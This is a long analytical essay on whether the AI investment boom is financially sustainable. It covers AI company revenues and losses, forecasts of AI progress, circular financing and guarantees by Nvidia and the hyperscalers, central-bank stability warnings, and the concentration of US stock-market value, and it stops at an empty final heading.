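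*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted second-quarter loss at $10.1 billion. The company still depends on investors to pay its suppliers, as it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). However, since revenue rose by about half, the loss per dollar of sales fell from around $1.50 to $1.09, which an optimist can take as a sign that OpenAI is growing towards profitability.

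OpenAI's recent growth is more worrying. Its annualised revenue (a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months is too short to establish a trend, but an industry that must grow by 57% a year needs revenue to rise by about 8% every two months.

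The two companies have combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion, a large part of any industry total. They sell similar products, but one is close to covering its costs and the other is far from it. This suggests that a frontier AI company can become profitable at present prices, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Current AI revenue comes from existing models, but much of the planned spending makes sense only if later models can do far more. The financial dispute is therefore partly about AI progress.

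The $1.8 trillion in annual revenue that the planned data centres would need equals 18 million salaries of $100,000. If employers paid AI suppliers a quarter of each salary they saved, AI would have to do the work of 72 million people earning that much. AI could also earn money by making workers more productive or by doing work that nobody does today, but a somewhat better chatbot would be unlikely to bring in enough.

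The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. These forecasts concern different events, and AI could automate AI research years before it automates everything else. But the Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so it and Erdil still disagree widely.

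These dates matter to investors because chips wear out. A chip bought in 2026 that lasts five years will still be working if highly capable AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, and its owner could share in the gains. If full automation comes in 2040, even chips bought in 2030 will have worn out by then. Under Erdil's forecast, the spending planned for this decade would have to pay for itself through partial automation.

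Anthropic's plans are closer to the first forecast. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic adds that it may "imminently" reach the point where AI dramatically speeds up its research. The company knows more than outsiders about its unreleased models, but it was also selling shares at the time.

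Tests on real work are less encouraging than the forecasts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Investors who looked only at benchmarks would therefore have missed a difference that matters to customers.

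But a model can be worth buying even if it doesn't match a skilled employee. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when its models still fell short of Epoch's standard. Customers will pay for a good first draft of a program or an analysis if correcting it is cheaper than starting from scratch. The test is therefore more relevant to the $1.8 trillion, which requires AI to take over whole jobs, than to the $300 billion that customers already pay.

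### Why capable models may not be profitable

Even if the AI Futures Project is right, AI companies may not be able to charge much for their models, because they compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Ornn found that an open-weight model could complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar ability. At some levels of ability, though, the closed model was cheaper, and the best models were all closed.

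A company with a short lead over its rivals has little time to recover the cost of developing a model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a free rival catches up and competition removes the profit. The company breaks even if its lead lasts three months and loses $1 billion if it lasts two, however useful the model is. It must then spend another $3 billion on the next model to regain the lead.

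Anthropic's results contain some evidence of this pressure. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have risen by $6.0 billion without price cuts on new models and contractual discounts. So far lower prices have reduced the company's growth by only a tenth, and many customers evidently still pay extra for the best model.

Falling costs may not help the builders either. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If competition forced the builders to pass a tenfold saving on to customers, customers would have to use ten times as much AI to keep revenue the same. Usage may well grow that much, because cheaper AI is worth using for many more tasks, but revenue also has to grow, so usage would have to rise more than tenfold.

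Competition between models does less harm to data-centre owners, because open-weight models need chips too. Ornn calculated that the old A100 could run one such model, gpt-oss-120b, more cheaply than the H100. This could help explain why A100s remain in demand, though Ornn did not establish that open-weight models were the cause. Cheap models could therefore ruin some AI companies while keeping data centres busy. Data-centre owners would lose only if customers' total spending on computing was too low or if, as in the earlier example, too many owners had built at once.

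### Figures to watch

What users pay and what chips rent for after the shortage are better evidence of whether AI revenue can repay the spending than Nvidia's sales or the hyperscalers' spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) reports an unverified projection that OpenAI will take in $105 billion in revenue and use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027.

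If the four hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and three quarters of it is for AI, the revenue their data centres need will rise by about $225 billion a year.

| Figure | Latest value | Would support the optimists | Would support the doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's AI revenue | Just under $300bn a year | A rise of more than $225bn once the 2027 data centres are running | A much smaller rise while building continues |
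| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $50bn, flat for two months | Growth that puts $105bn for 2027 within reach | Little growth by mid-2027 |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | 15%, down from 19% | A rise as long-term capacity replaces short-term rentals | A further fall after that change |
| H100 rent | $2.74 an hour in October transactions | Little change once Vera Rubin chips are plentiful | A fall towards $1.50 |
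| Anthropic's revenue lost to price cuts | $600m in a quarter, a tenth of growth | A small and steady share | A share that grows each quarter |
| Lag of open-weight models | About three months | A longer lag, or customers who stay despite cheaper rivals | A shorter lag and falling prices |
| Epoch AI's tests on its own work | No model met the staff standard on any task | Models that meet it on most tasks | Higher benchmark scores without better work |

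## Whether debt and circular deals make the boom fragile

A fall in AI shares does more damage if investors borrowed to buy the shares or to build AI data centres. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and then loses 30% of its value. If the owners paid with their savings, they lose $30 million and no one else loses anything. If they put in $20 million and borrowed the rest, they lose all $20 million, and the lender recovers only $70 million of its $80 million. If the lender borrowed $72 million to make the loan, it can't repay its own creditors in full either.

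For most of the boom this danger was small because the largest builders paid for their data centres out of profits, but in 2026 they began to borrow heavily.

### Who pays for the data centres

The hyperscalers' own businesses probably still cover most of their capital expenditure, since Roach says their combined cash flow is only now turning negative. But Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) finds their free cash flow is falling fast, which makes debt increasingly necessary.

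The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). The Bank counts Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The five other than Oracle plan to spend up to $828 billion this year, and the bonds equal a little over a third of that. Some of the bond money may go to other uses, such as repaying old debt or buying stakes in AI companies.

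The table includes Lamont's figure for share sales and figures from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes that report. The table's rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Source of money | Latest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Probably most of the hyperscalers' spending | Cash from their existing businesses |
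| New shares | $276 billion, after buybacks | The Magnificent Seven, twelve months to November |
| Hyperscalers' bonds | More than $305 billion | Six companies, all of 2026 |
| All debt for advanced computing | More than $680 billion by October | Hyperscalers and other borrowers; $130 billion in all of 2023 |
| Private credit | Hard to measure | Loans from investment funds and other lenders outside the banks and bond market |
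| Leases | More than $1 trillion | Contracts that seven companies have signed but that have not started |

Technology companies with investment-grade credit ratings have taken on most of the new debt, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's report. Rating agencies consider companies with these ratings unlikely to default. The IMF worries more about neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out computing power, because they carry more debt and are less profitable.

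AI companies also issue a large share of new corporate bonds. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' share of investment-grade corporate bond issuance at around 8%, and the IMF puts it at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024. The Federal Reserve's figure is much higher, at 31%, because it covers more AI borrowers and excludes banks and other financial companies from the total. A pension fund or insurer that buys a broad mix of new corporate bonds therefore lends more to AI companies than it did two years ago, regardless of its view of AI.

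### A circular deal step by step

Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents out Nvidia's chips, show how circular financing works.

1. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares. The shares count as an investment in Nvidia's accounts, so buying them did not reduce its profit.
2. CoreWeave adds this cash to much larger sums from lenders, equips data centres and buys Nvidia's chips for them.
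3. Nvidia records the full price of the chips as revenue when it delivers them.
4. CoreWeave rents the chips to AI companies and uses the rent to repay its lenders.
5. If CoreWeave cannot rent out all its capacity, Nvidia must buy what is left. CoreWeave disclosed this promise in September 2025, as part of an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. It lasts until April 2032.

Suppose CoreWeave spent all of Nvidia's $2 billion investment on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would have its cash back, still own the shares, and report $2 billion of revenue and, at its recent margin of 56%, $1.1 billion of profit. Investors who looked only at sales and profit would see a healthy business. If the shares later became worthless, Nvidia would record a $2 billion loss, leaving it $0.9 billion worse off overall. The deal would cost Nvidia more if another customer would have paid cash for the same chips, because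 Nvidia would then have given up $2 billion that it could have kept.

If CoreWeave failed, its shareholders, including Nvidia, would lose their money first. Its lenders would then lose whatever part of their loans the chips and other assets did not cover. Nvidia would keep the payments for chips it had already delivered, but it would lose a customer, and CoreWeave's used chips might compete with Nvidia's new ones.

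### Four ways to support a customer

A supplier's risk depends on the kind of support it gives.

| Support | Supplier's cost at the start | If the customer does well | If the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | The price of the shares | The stake gains value, with no upper limit | The supplier gets money only after all lenders, and probably loses everything |
| Loan | The amount of the loan | The customer repays it with interest | The supplier shares what is left with other lenders |
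| Guarantee | Nothing | The supplier pays nothing and may earn a fee | The supplier pays what the customer owed |
| Promise to buy unused capacity | Nothing | Other buyers take the capacity | The supplier pays for computing power, which it can at least use, if the data centre still runs |

A supplier's guarantees and promises to buy are easy to overlook because the supplier pays nothing unless something goes wrong. They also let a customer borrow more cheaply, because lenders consider the supplier's credit as well as the customer's.

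Nvidia holds $99 billion of stakes in its customers, about half of it in leading AI model companies, according to *The downfall of Jensen Huang, AI's $5.7 trillion man* (Kahn, 2026). Nvidia has also pledged $170 billion to help AI companies and neoclouds obtain financing, including $105 billion in guarantees to OpenAI for a single facility in Ohio. OpenAI is losing money, so its lenders have good reason to want a guarantee from a richer company.

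If Nvidia had to pay the full $105 billion, it would lose about 40% of a year's profit at the latest rate. It could probably recover part of this by finding another tenant for the site. But OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, and other tenants would then be hard to find.

### Lucent's loans before 2001

Critics of Nvidia's deals often compare them with those of Lucent, the largest US maker of telecoms equipment in the late 1990s. By 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, nearly a quarter of its yearly sales of roughly $34 billion. One customer, Winstar, was a young company that offered high-speed connections to office buildings. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, much of it to buy Lucent equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

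Lucent's loans raised its sales while the boom lasted. When the customers ran out of money, it lost both the loans and the orders.

Nvidia's $170 billion of credit support equals about 37% of its yearly sales at the latest quarterly rate, so on this measure it has promised more than Lucent had. That figure excludes its stakes in customers. But Nvidia can afford much larger losses. Lucent's $8 billion was more than it had ever earned in a year, whereas Nvidia earns $170 billion in about eight months. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a risk to Nvidia's sales than of a risk to its survival.

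According to 樊, the Federal Reserve also compares the data centre boom with the telecoms boom and thinks investment may soon grow faster than it did then.

### Whether this is ordinary supplier finance

Defenders of these deals can say that suppliers of expensive equipment have long helped customers pay for it. Car makers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers lend to airlines. A supplier also knows its equipment well, so it may be better than a bank at judging what a used chip is worth.

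They can add that Nvidia does not need to finance its customers to sell its chips. Kahn reports that the chips are sold out and under contract through the next year. If other customers are waiting, Nvidia's support determines who gets the chips but has little effect on how many it sells. Nvidia could have a sound reason to support smaller buyers, since some of its best customers are designing their own chips.

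However, a long queue is weaker evidence of demand if Nvidia is helping some of the companies in it to pay. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank similarly calls underlying demand "hard to gauge" because of circular financing. If Nvidia stops offering guarantees, customers who would not have ordered without them may leave the queue.

The claim that the deals are small beside total sales is only partly right. Nvidia's stakes equal 22% of a year's sales, so the cash it put into customers probably paid for only a modest part of what it sold. Its guarantees matter more, because a company can guarantee far more borrowing than it could fund in cash. Kahn reports that Nvidia has also discussed backing a $500 billion plan to turn AI chips into tradable securities. Its guarantees could become several times larger, depending on how much of the plan it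 agreed to cover.

### Promises that do not appear as debt

Like Nvidia, other large companies have promised to support others. The Federal Reserve examined seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg reports that they have roughly $800 billion of debt, more than $1 trillion of signed leases that have not started, and more than $2 trillion of other commitments. These include take-or-pay contracts, under which a company must pay for a service whether or not it uses it, and guarantees of what equipment will be worth when it is old.

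Such promises are less of a burden than the same amount of debt, partly because the companies will pay over many years. A lease that costs $1 trillion in equal payments over 15 years is worth about $650 billion today at an interest rate of 6%. The tenant also gets the use of a data centre. But if demand is weak, the company still owes rent on a building it does not need.

A developer with a weak credit rating can also borrow the cost of construction against the rent from a long lease, if the tenant is a hyperscaler with good credit, such as Microsoft. Lenders are fairly safe while the lease lasts. If it ends before the developer has repaid the loan, they depend on the developer finding a new tenant.

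Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral for loans. Suppose the maker guarantees that a $40,000 chip will be worth $15,000 after four years. If the chip then sells for $6,000, the maker owes $9,000. Resale values will probably be lowest when demand for computing is weak, which is also when the maker sells fewer new chips. The dispute over how long chips stay useful therefore affects Nvidia and the lenders as well as the companies that bought the chips.

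High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of the debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private credit funds and utilities that take part in AI financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The Federal Reserve still calls the banking system sound and resilient. Exposure is the most that banks could lose, and much of it is to companies that could repay even if AI revenue fell sharply.

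### The Bank of England's report of 26 November

The Bank of England was more worried about the links between lenders than about any one borrower. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. That figure measures possible exposure and includes no estimate of losses, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure at Slightly More Than $4* (2026).

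The Bank describes several ways stress could spread, including through investors who lend in more than one market. AI companies now raise money from investment-grade bonds, riskier loans, private credit and shares, and the Bank expects their funding needs to grow again in 2027. An investor who loses money on one of these may have to sell others or stop lending. The AI industry, including chip makers and data centre operators, already borrows more than the governments of some large economies, such as the UK, so if lenders withdrew, it would affect a large part of the bond market.

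Stress could also spread because it is unclear who would bear the losses, and lenders who cannot tell which borrowers are safe may avoid all of them. Companies often place a data centre in a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Hyperscalers then support the vehicle with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees. The same company may finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services, so if the project failed, the company could lose money in all three roles. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that such opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reports.

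Hedge funds could spread losses from AI shares to government bonds. Suppose a fund uses $10 million of its own money and $40 million of borrowed money to buy $50 million of shares. A 10% fall costs it $5 million, half of its own money. To return to its original ratio of debt to capital, it must sell $20 million of its remaining $45 million of assets. If it also owns government bonds, which are easier to sell, it may sell those first. Enough such sales would raise interest rates for governments and for borrowers far from the AI industry. According to Stan, hedge funds' gross share positions and margin loans (money that investors borrow from brokers to buy shares) together equal about 15% of the GDP of advanced economies.

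The Bank thinks the AI industry's demand for money may already be pushing up inflation-adjusted interest rates around the world, even without a crash. Lower-rated AI borrowers also pay a larger premium over government bonds than before. This can be a healthy sign, because it means lenders are charging weak borrowers more for risk.

So far, the Bank has found little damage outside AI shares. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week before the report, partly in response to the change of chief executive at Nvidia. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but spillovers to other markets were limited and the UK financial system proved resilient. This is evidence that a large fall in AI shares need not cause a financial crisis. But prices partly recovered within days, which left little time for losses to reach the owners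 of data centre debt. Companies are more likely to default on their debt after a year or two of disappointing revenue than after a bad week in the stock market.

### The IMF's wrong-way risk

In April 2026 the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would hurt companies that relied on circular financing but have only a modest effect on financial stability. By October it had named a fall in the value of AI-related assets as one of the three main risks to the financial system, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

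IMF staff had by then reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors, led by hyperscalers, provided about $300 billion of equity alongside $650 billion of debt, and in return AI companies promised to buy $1.4 trillion of services or chips. The companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt. A few companies account for most of the financing and promised revenue.

The IMF calls the danger in these deals "wrong-way risk", in which an investment loses value just when the investor's other income falls. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, explain that trouble at an AI company would lower its investors' revenue forecasts and the value of their stakes, which would also weaken the debt in the deals. For example, a cloud company might buy a $3 billion stake in an AI company, which then promises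 to rent $14 billion of computing power from it. If the AI company fails, the cloud company loses its stake and whatever part of the $14 billion it has not yet received, and it may already have borrowed to build the data centres. An investor with the same stake but no business ties to the AI company would lose only the $3 billion.

The IMF also tested how banks would cope with a severe downturn, though not one caused specifically by AI. It found that banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. These banks' links with funds and other lenders outside the banking system are growing. The result gives some reason to doubt that banks everywhere could absorb AI losses as easily as the Federal Reserve expects American banks to.

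### Why central banks do not say whether AI is a bubble

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in November that "bubble spotting is an imprecise science", according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He said investors could lose money even if AI is useful, because profits might be lower or arrive later than they expect, or because they might have priced competing companies as if all of them would succeed. He did not say whether any of this had happened.

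Central banks can leave the question open because their main responsibility is to limit the damage from a fall in prices. The May edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) examines weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing, separately from the events that might expose them. The IMF makes the same distinction. It thinks a fall in AI asset prices would not necessarily threaten financial stability by itself, but could if debt and other weaknesses made it worse, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026).

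A bank supervisor can ask whether a lender would survive a 40% fall in AI shares without knowing how likely the fall is. In the example at the start of this section, the data centre's lender was in danger because it had so little capital of its own, whether or not the price was reasonable. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment, Lichtenberg reports.

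The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and other firms in September and October, and 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring. The sample is small, and some contacts were thinking of AI-driven cyberattacks, so the survey does not show that most of them expect share prices to fall.

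The Federal Reserve says share valuations are high by historical standards, and the European Central Bank says they depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". But high prices may turn out to be justified, and neither institution predicts whether or when they will fall.

The IMF wants governments to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, partly by requiring banks to hold more capital against such loans and to avoid lending too much to one sector. These rules would make a crash less harmful, but they would also prevent some loans to data centres that would have paid off. How strict the rules should be therefore depends partly on how likely a crash is.

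## Whether the concentration of market value is dangerous

Savers can have too much money in one sector, often through an index fund. Such a fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, in the same proportions as the list. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in November 2026 the ten largest US companies made up 40% of the S&P 500, and that eight of them were technology companies. A saver who put $100 into an S&P 500 fund was therefore putting $40 into those ten companies.

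### How concentrated the US market is

The ten largest companies made up a record 43% of the S&P 500 in July (Greenberg 2026, *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*), up from 17% in 2015 (Carlson 2026, *It's a Concentrated World*). The share of AI companies is harder to state because there is no agreed list of them. The Magnificent Seven, a rough stand-in, made up just over 30% of the whole US market in February (Haghani and White 2026, *Concentrating on Concentration*).

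*Stock Market Concentration* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024) traces the ten largest companies' share of the whole US market back to 1950 and quotes an estimate for 1900. The last row of the table converts the S&P 500 figure for November to a share of the whole market, using the paper's estimate that the index covers about 80% of it.

| Year | Ten largest companies' share of the US market |
|---|---|
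| 1900 | About 38% |
| 1963 | 30% |
| 1993 | 12% |
| 2000 | Below 30% |
| 2014 | 14% |
| 2023 | 27% |
| November 2026 | About 32% |

The market is therefore slightly more concentrated than in 1963 and clearly more so than in 1993. Morningstar's *Stock market concentration has surpassed its 1930s peak* makes a stronger claim, but whether it is true depends on how many companies one counts. Haghani and White cite a study by Bye, Kvaerner and Werker in which the seven largest companies made up about a third of the market's value in May 1932, roughly the same share as the Magnificent Seven now.

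Other countries' stock markets are often more concentrated than the US market. At the end of 2023 the US was the fourth least concentrated of twelve large markets, and the phone maker Nokia once made up two-thirds of Finland's. But buying foreign shares gives a fund only limited protection, because the US now accounts for three-quarters of the value of all developed markets. A fund that owned every share in those markets would still have about a quarter of its money in the same ten US companies.

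### Their share of profits

Mauboussin and Callahan found that in 2023 the ten largest companies had 27% of the market's value and earned 69% of its economic profit. Economic profit is what a company earns beyond the return its investors require. For example, a company that earns 20% on $100 billion of capital, when investors require 8%, has an economic profit of $12 billion.

That comparison makes the largest companies' share look bigger, because the total subtracts the shortfalls of companies that earn less than investors require. For example, if the top ten have an economic profit of $69 billion, other successful companies have $131 billion, and the rest fall short by $100 billion, the net total is $100 billion. The top ten then have 69% of the net total but only about 35% of the $200 billion that successful companies earned.

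The comparison is less favourable when it uses ordinary profits. Haghani and White put the Magnificent Seven's price-earnings ratio at 35, based on the past year's profits. If the ratio for the whole market was between 25 and 30, the seven companies earned 21% to 26% of profits while making up 30% of the value. Investors were paying more for each dollar of the seven's profits than for a dollar of profit elsewhere in the market, presumably because they expected the seven to grow faster.

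At the end of 1999, the three largest companies, Microsoft, General Electric and Cisco, traded at 65, 42 and 97 times the next year's expected profit. At the end of 2023, the ratios for Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet were much lower, at 29, 31 and 21. The largest companies' market values are better supported by profits than they were in 1999, unless the AI spending boom has inflated those profits.

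### Two ways to measure concentration

The top-ten share is easy to understand, but it ignores how value is divided among the ten. Kritzman and Turkington (2025), in *The Fallacy of Concentration*, use the effective number of companies instead:

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Each w is one company's share of the index. If 500 companies have equal shares of 0.2%, the squares add up to 0.002 and the effective number is 500. If one company is the whole index, the effective number is 1.

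Suppose seven companies have 5% each and 493 others share the remaining 65% equally. The squares of the shares add up to 7 × 0.05² + 493 × 0.00132² = 0.0184, so the effective number is about 54. If one of the seven had 17% and the other six had 3% each, their combined share would still be 35%, but the effective number would be only 28.

Kritzman and Turkington found that the effective number for the S&P 500 in May 2025 was near its lowest since their data began in 1998. Across 49 industries, it was about 11, close to earlier lows since 1926. *A Cap-Axis Integral Diagnostic of Factor Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between the actual and effective numbers of companies. The group of the largest US companies averaged 160 members between 1967 and 2024, but its effective number was about 65.

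A company's weight in an index also determines how far a fall in its share price lowers the index. If seven companies make up 35% of an index and their share prices fall by 40% while the rest don't change, the index falls by 0.35 × 40% = 14%. The table shows what happens if the other companies' share prices move too.

| Change in the other companies | Change in the index |
|---|---|
| +10% | −7.5% |
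| 0% | −14% |
| −10% | −20.5% |
| −20% | −27% |
| −40% | −40% |

A fall in the seven alone would cause a correction. The others would have to fall by only a little over 9% to turn it into a bear market.

### Why a few companies dominate

Those who think concentration is harmless argue that a few companies have always produced most of the stock market's gains. The best-known evidence comes from Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, who found in *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (2018) that the best 4% of US companies accounted for the market's entire net gain since 1926. Net gain is what shareholders earned beyond the return on Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt. The other 96% together only matched Treasury bills.

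*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extended the study to 2025. Shareholders gained $91 trillion over the century, and 46 of the 29,081 companies accounted for half of it. About 59% of companies left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have. The gains have become more concentrated. Between 2017 and 2025, 13 companies produced half of the $48 trillion net gain, and Nvidia produced 9%.

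One reason is that gains, unlike losses, have no limit. The median share lost 7% over its lifetime, while the average gained more than 30,000%.

Concentration can arise even if no company is better than any other. Suppose 1,024 companies start at $1 each, and in every period half of the companies at each value double and the rest lose half their value. After ten periods, one company has doubled every time and is worth $1,024. Ten more have doubled nine times and halved once, so each is worth $256. These eleven companies, about 1% of the total, account for 38% of the market's value. Bye, Kvaerner and Werker obtained a similar result with a more realistic model, in which the companies start out identical and have ordinary volatility. After 50 years, about 1% of the companies made up a third of the market.

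Bessembinder's results weaken the argument that a concentrated market must be a bubble. But they offer little evidence about whether today's largest companies are good investments, because he identified the winners afterwards. In *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026), he warns that picking winners in advance is a very different task.

His figures for recent years also depend on the disputed prices. Nvidia's 9% comes to about $4.5 trillion at December 2025 prices, but the whole company was worth $3.8 trillion on 24 November 2026. If AI shares were overpriced in 2025, he counted some of that overpricing as wealth.

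### Whether 500 companies diversify the risk

Those who worry about concentration argue that the largest companies now depend on each other and on the same forecast that demand for AI will keep growing quickly. The hyperscalers all buy Nvidia's chips, and *Jensen Huang's looming ouster triggers an AI earthquake* (Basu, 2026) describes Nvidia's chips, investments and guarantees as supporting companies worth trillions of dollars.

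The largest companies used to come from a wider range of industries. The seven largest in May 1932 included a telephone company, an oil company, a car maker, a chemicals company and a tobacco company. Haghani and White write that the largest companies thirty years ago came from five industries, but they classify all of the Magnificent Seven as technology companies.

Neither the top-ten share nor the effective number captures this difference. For an index whose companies all have the same volatility σ, and in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, the volatility of the index is

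σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / effective number).

Correlation measures how closely two shares move together, from 0 for unrelated shares to 1 for shares that always move in step. Only the second term shrinks as the effective number rises, so owning more companies does not remove the risk they have in common. The table assumes a volatility of 30% for each company and a correlation of 0.3, except in the last row, where the correlation among the seven largest is 0.8.

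| Index of 500 companies | Effective number | Volatility of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 | 16.5% |
| Seven companies with 5% each | 54 | 16.8% |
| One with 17% and six with 3% each | 28 | 17.1% |
| Seven with 5% each that move closely together | 54 | 18.1% |

Making the companies very unequal in size adds little risk. Linking the seven largest adds more than twice as much risk as making one of them very large. The companies' links are therefore a stronger reason to worry about concentration than their size.

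*A two-Factor Asset Pricing Model and the Fat Tail Distribution* makes a more general argument against relying on the number of companies in an index. It considers markets in which the largest company is twice the size of the second-largest, three times the size of the third-largest, and so on. The effective number of companies is 28 in such a market of 500 and only about 50 in one of 5,000, so even somebody who owns the whole market keeps some risk from individual companies.

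Kritzman and Turkington reply that large companies are safer than small ones because they sell more products in more countries and can survive a local setback. They divided the S&P 500 by company size into five groups of equal total value. The group with the largest companies contained eight on average and the group with the smallest contained 328, yet the two groups' monthly returns were about equally volatile, at 18.5% and 19.1% a year.

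This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The three groups in between had a volatility of about 16%, so the eight largest companies were riskier than most of the index. The data also run from 1998 to 2025, and for much of that period the largest companies were in different industries.

### Whether concentration predicts returns

If concentration were dangerous, investors should have done better by owning fewer shares when it was high. Kritzman and Turkington tested this with data going back to 1926. Each month their rule compared the effective number with its past values. If the market was less concentrated than in 80% of earlier months, the rule put 80% of the money into shares and the rest into cash, and if it was less concentrated than in only 10%, the rule put 10% into shares.

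The rule earned 4.7% a year more than cash, compared with 5.6% for an investor who kept a fixed proportion in shares equal to the rule's average. It was also more volatile. Haghani and White ran a similar test with three other measures of concentration and found almost no difference between changing the proportion and keeping it fixed. Kritzman and Turkington also looked at ten industry sectors over 26 years and found that a sector's concentration barely predicted its return, volatility or largest loss in the following year.

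Mauboussin and Callahan address a different question, although their results seem to suggest the opposite. The S&P 500 returned 23.5% a year from 1994 to 1999, while concentration was rising, and 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2013, while it was falling. An investor could not have used this pattern, because nobody knew in December 1999 that concentration was about to fall. Carlson calls concentration a feature of rising markets, which fits these figures but does not help predict when the rise will end.

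There is some evidence that the largest company tends to underperform the market. From 1950 to 2023 it returned an average of 1.9 percentage points a year less than the S&P 500, while the second- and third-largest companies beat the index. But from 2014 to 2023 the largest company beat the index by almost 16 points a year.

Concentration may be more useful for choosing between types of fund. An equal-weighted fund puts the same amount into every company, so it depends less on the largest companies. Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026) report in *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* that it tends to do worse than an ordinary index fund while concentration is rising. They designed strategies that use forecasts of concentration to switch between the two. In tests on data from 1995 to 2024, the strategies earned more than either fund after trading costs. This result concerns which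 shares do better, not whether the whole market will fall, and strategies that work on past data often do worse afterwards.

Avoiding the largest companies is also risky. Brøgger, Koëter and van Dijk (2026), in *FOMO in equity markets?*, built thousands of random portfolios from global shares between 1985 and 2023. Among portfolios of 100 shares, a lucky one beat cash by about 8.6% a year and an unlucky one by only about 5%. Much of the difference came from whether a portfolio happened to include the few best-performing companies. An investor who leaves out Nvidia and Microsoft because they are large is betting that the next big winners will be other companies.

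Mauboussin and Callahan cite a 2024 survey in which 30% of financial economists thought that investors who want a well-diversified fund should consider alternatives to ordinary indexes, 45% disagreed and the rest were uncertain. Lamont argued the same year that higher concentration does not mean higher risk. This is compatible with his later warning of a bubble, because a few companies can dominate a market at fair prices and a bubble can involve hundreds of small companies.

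### The fall of November 2026

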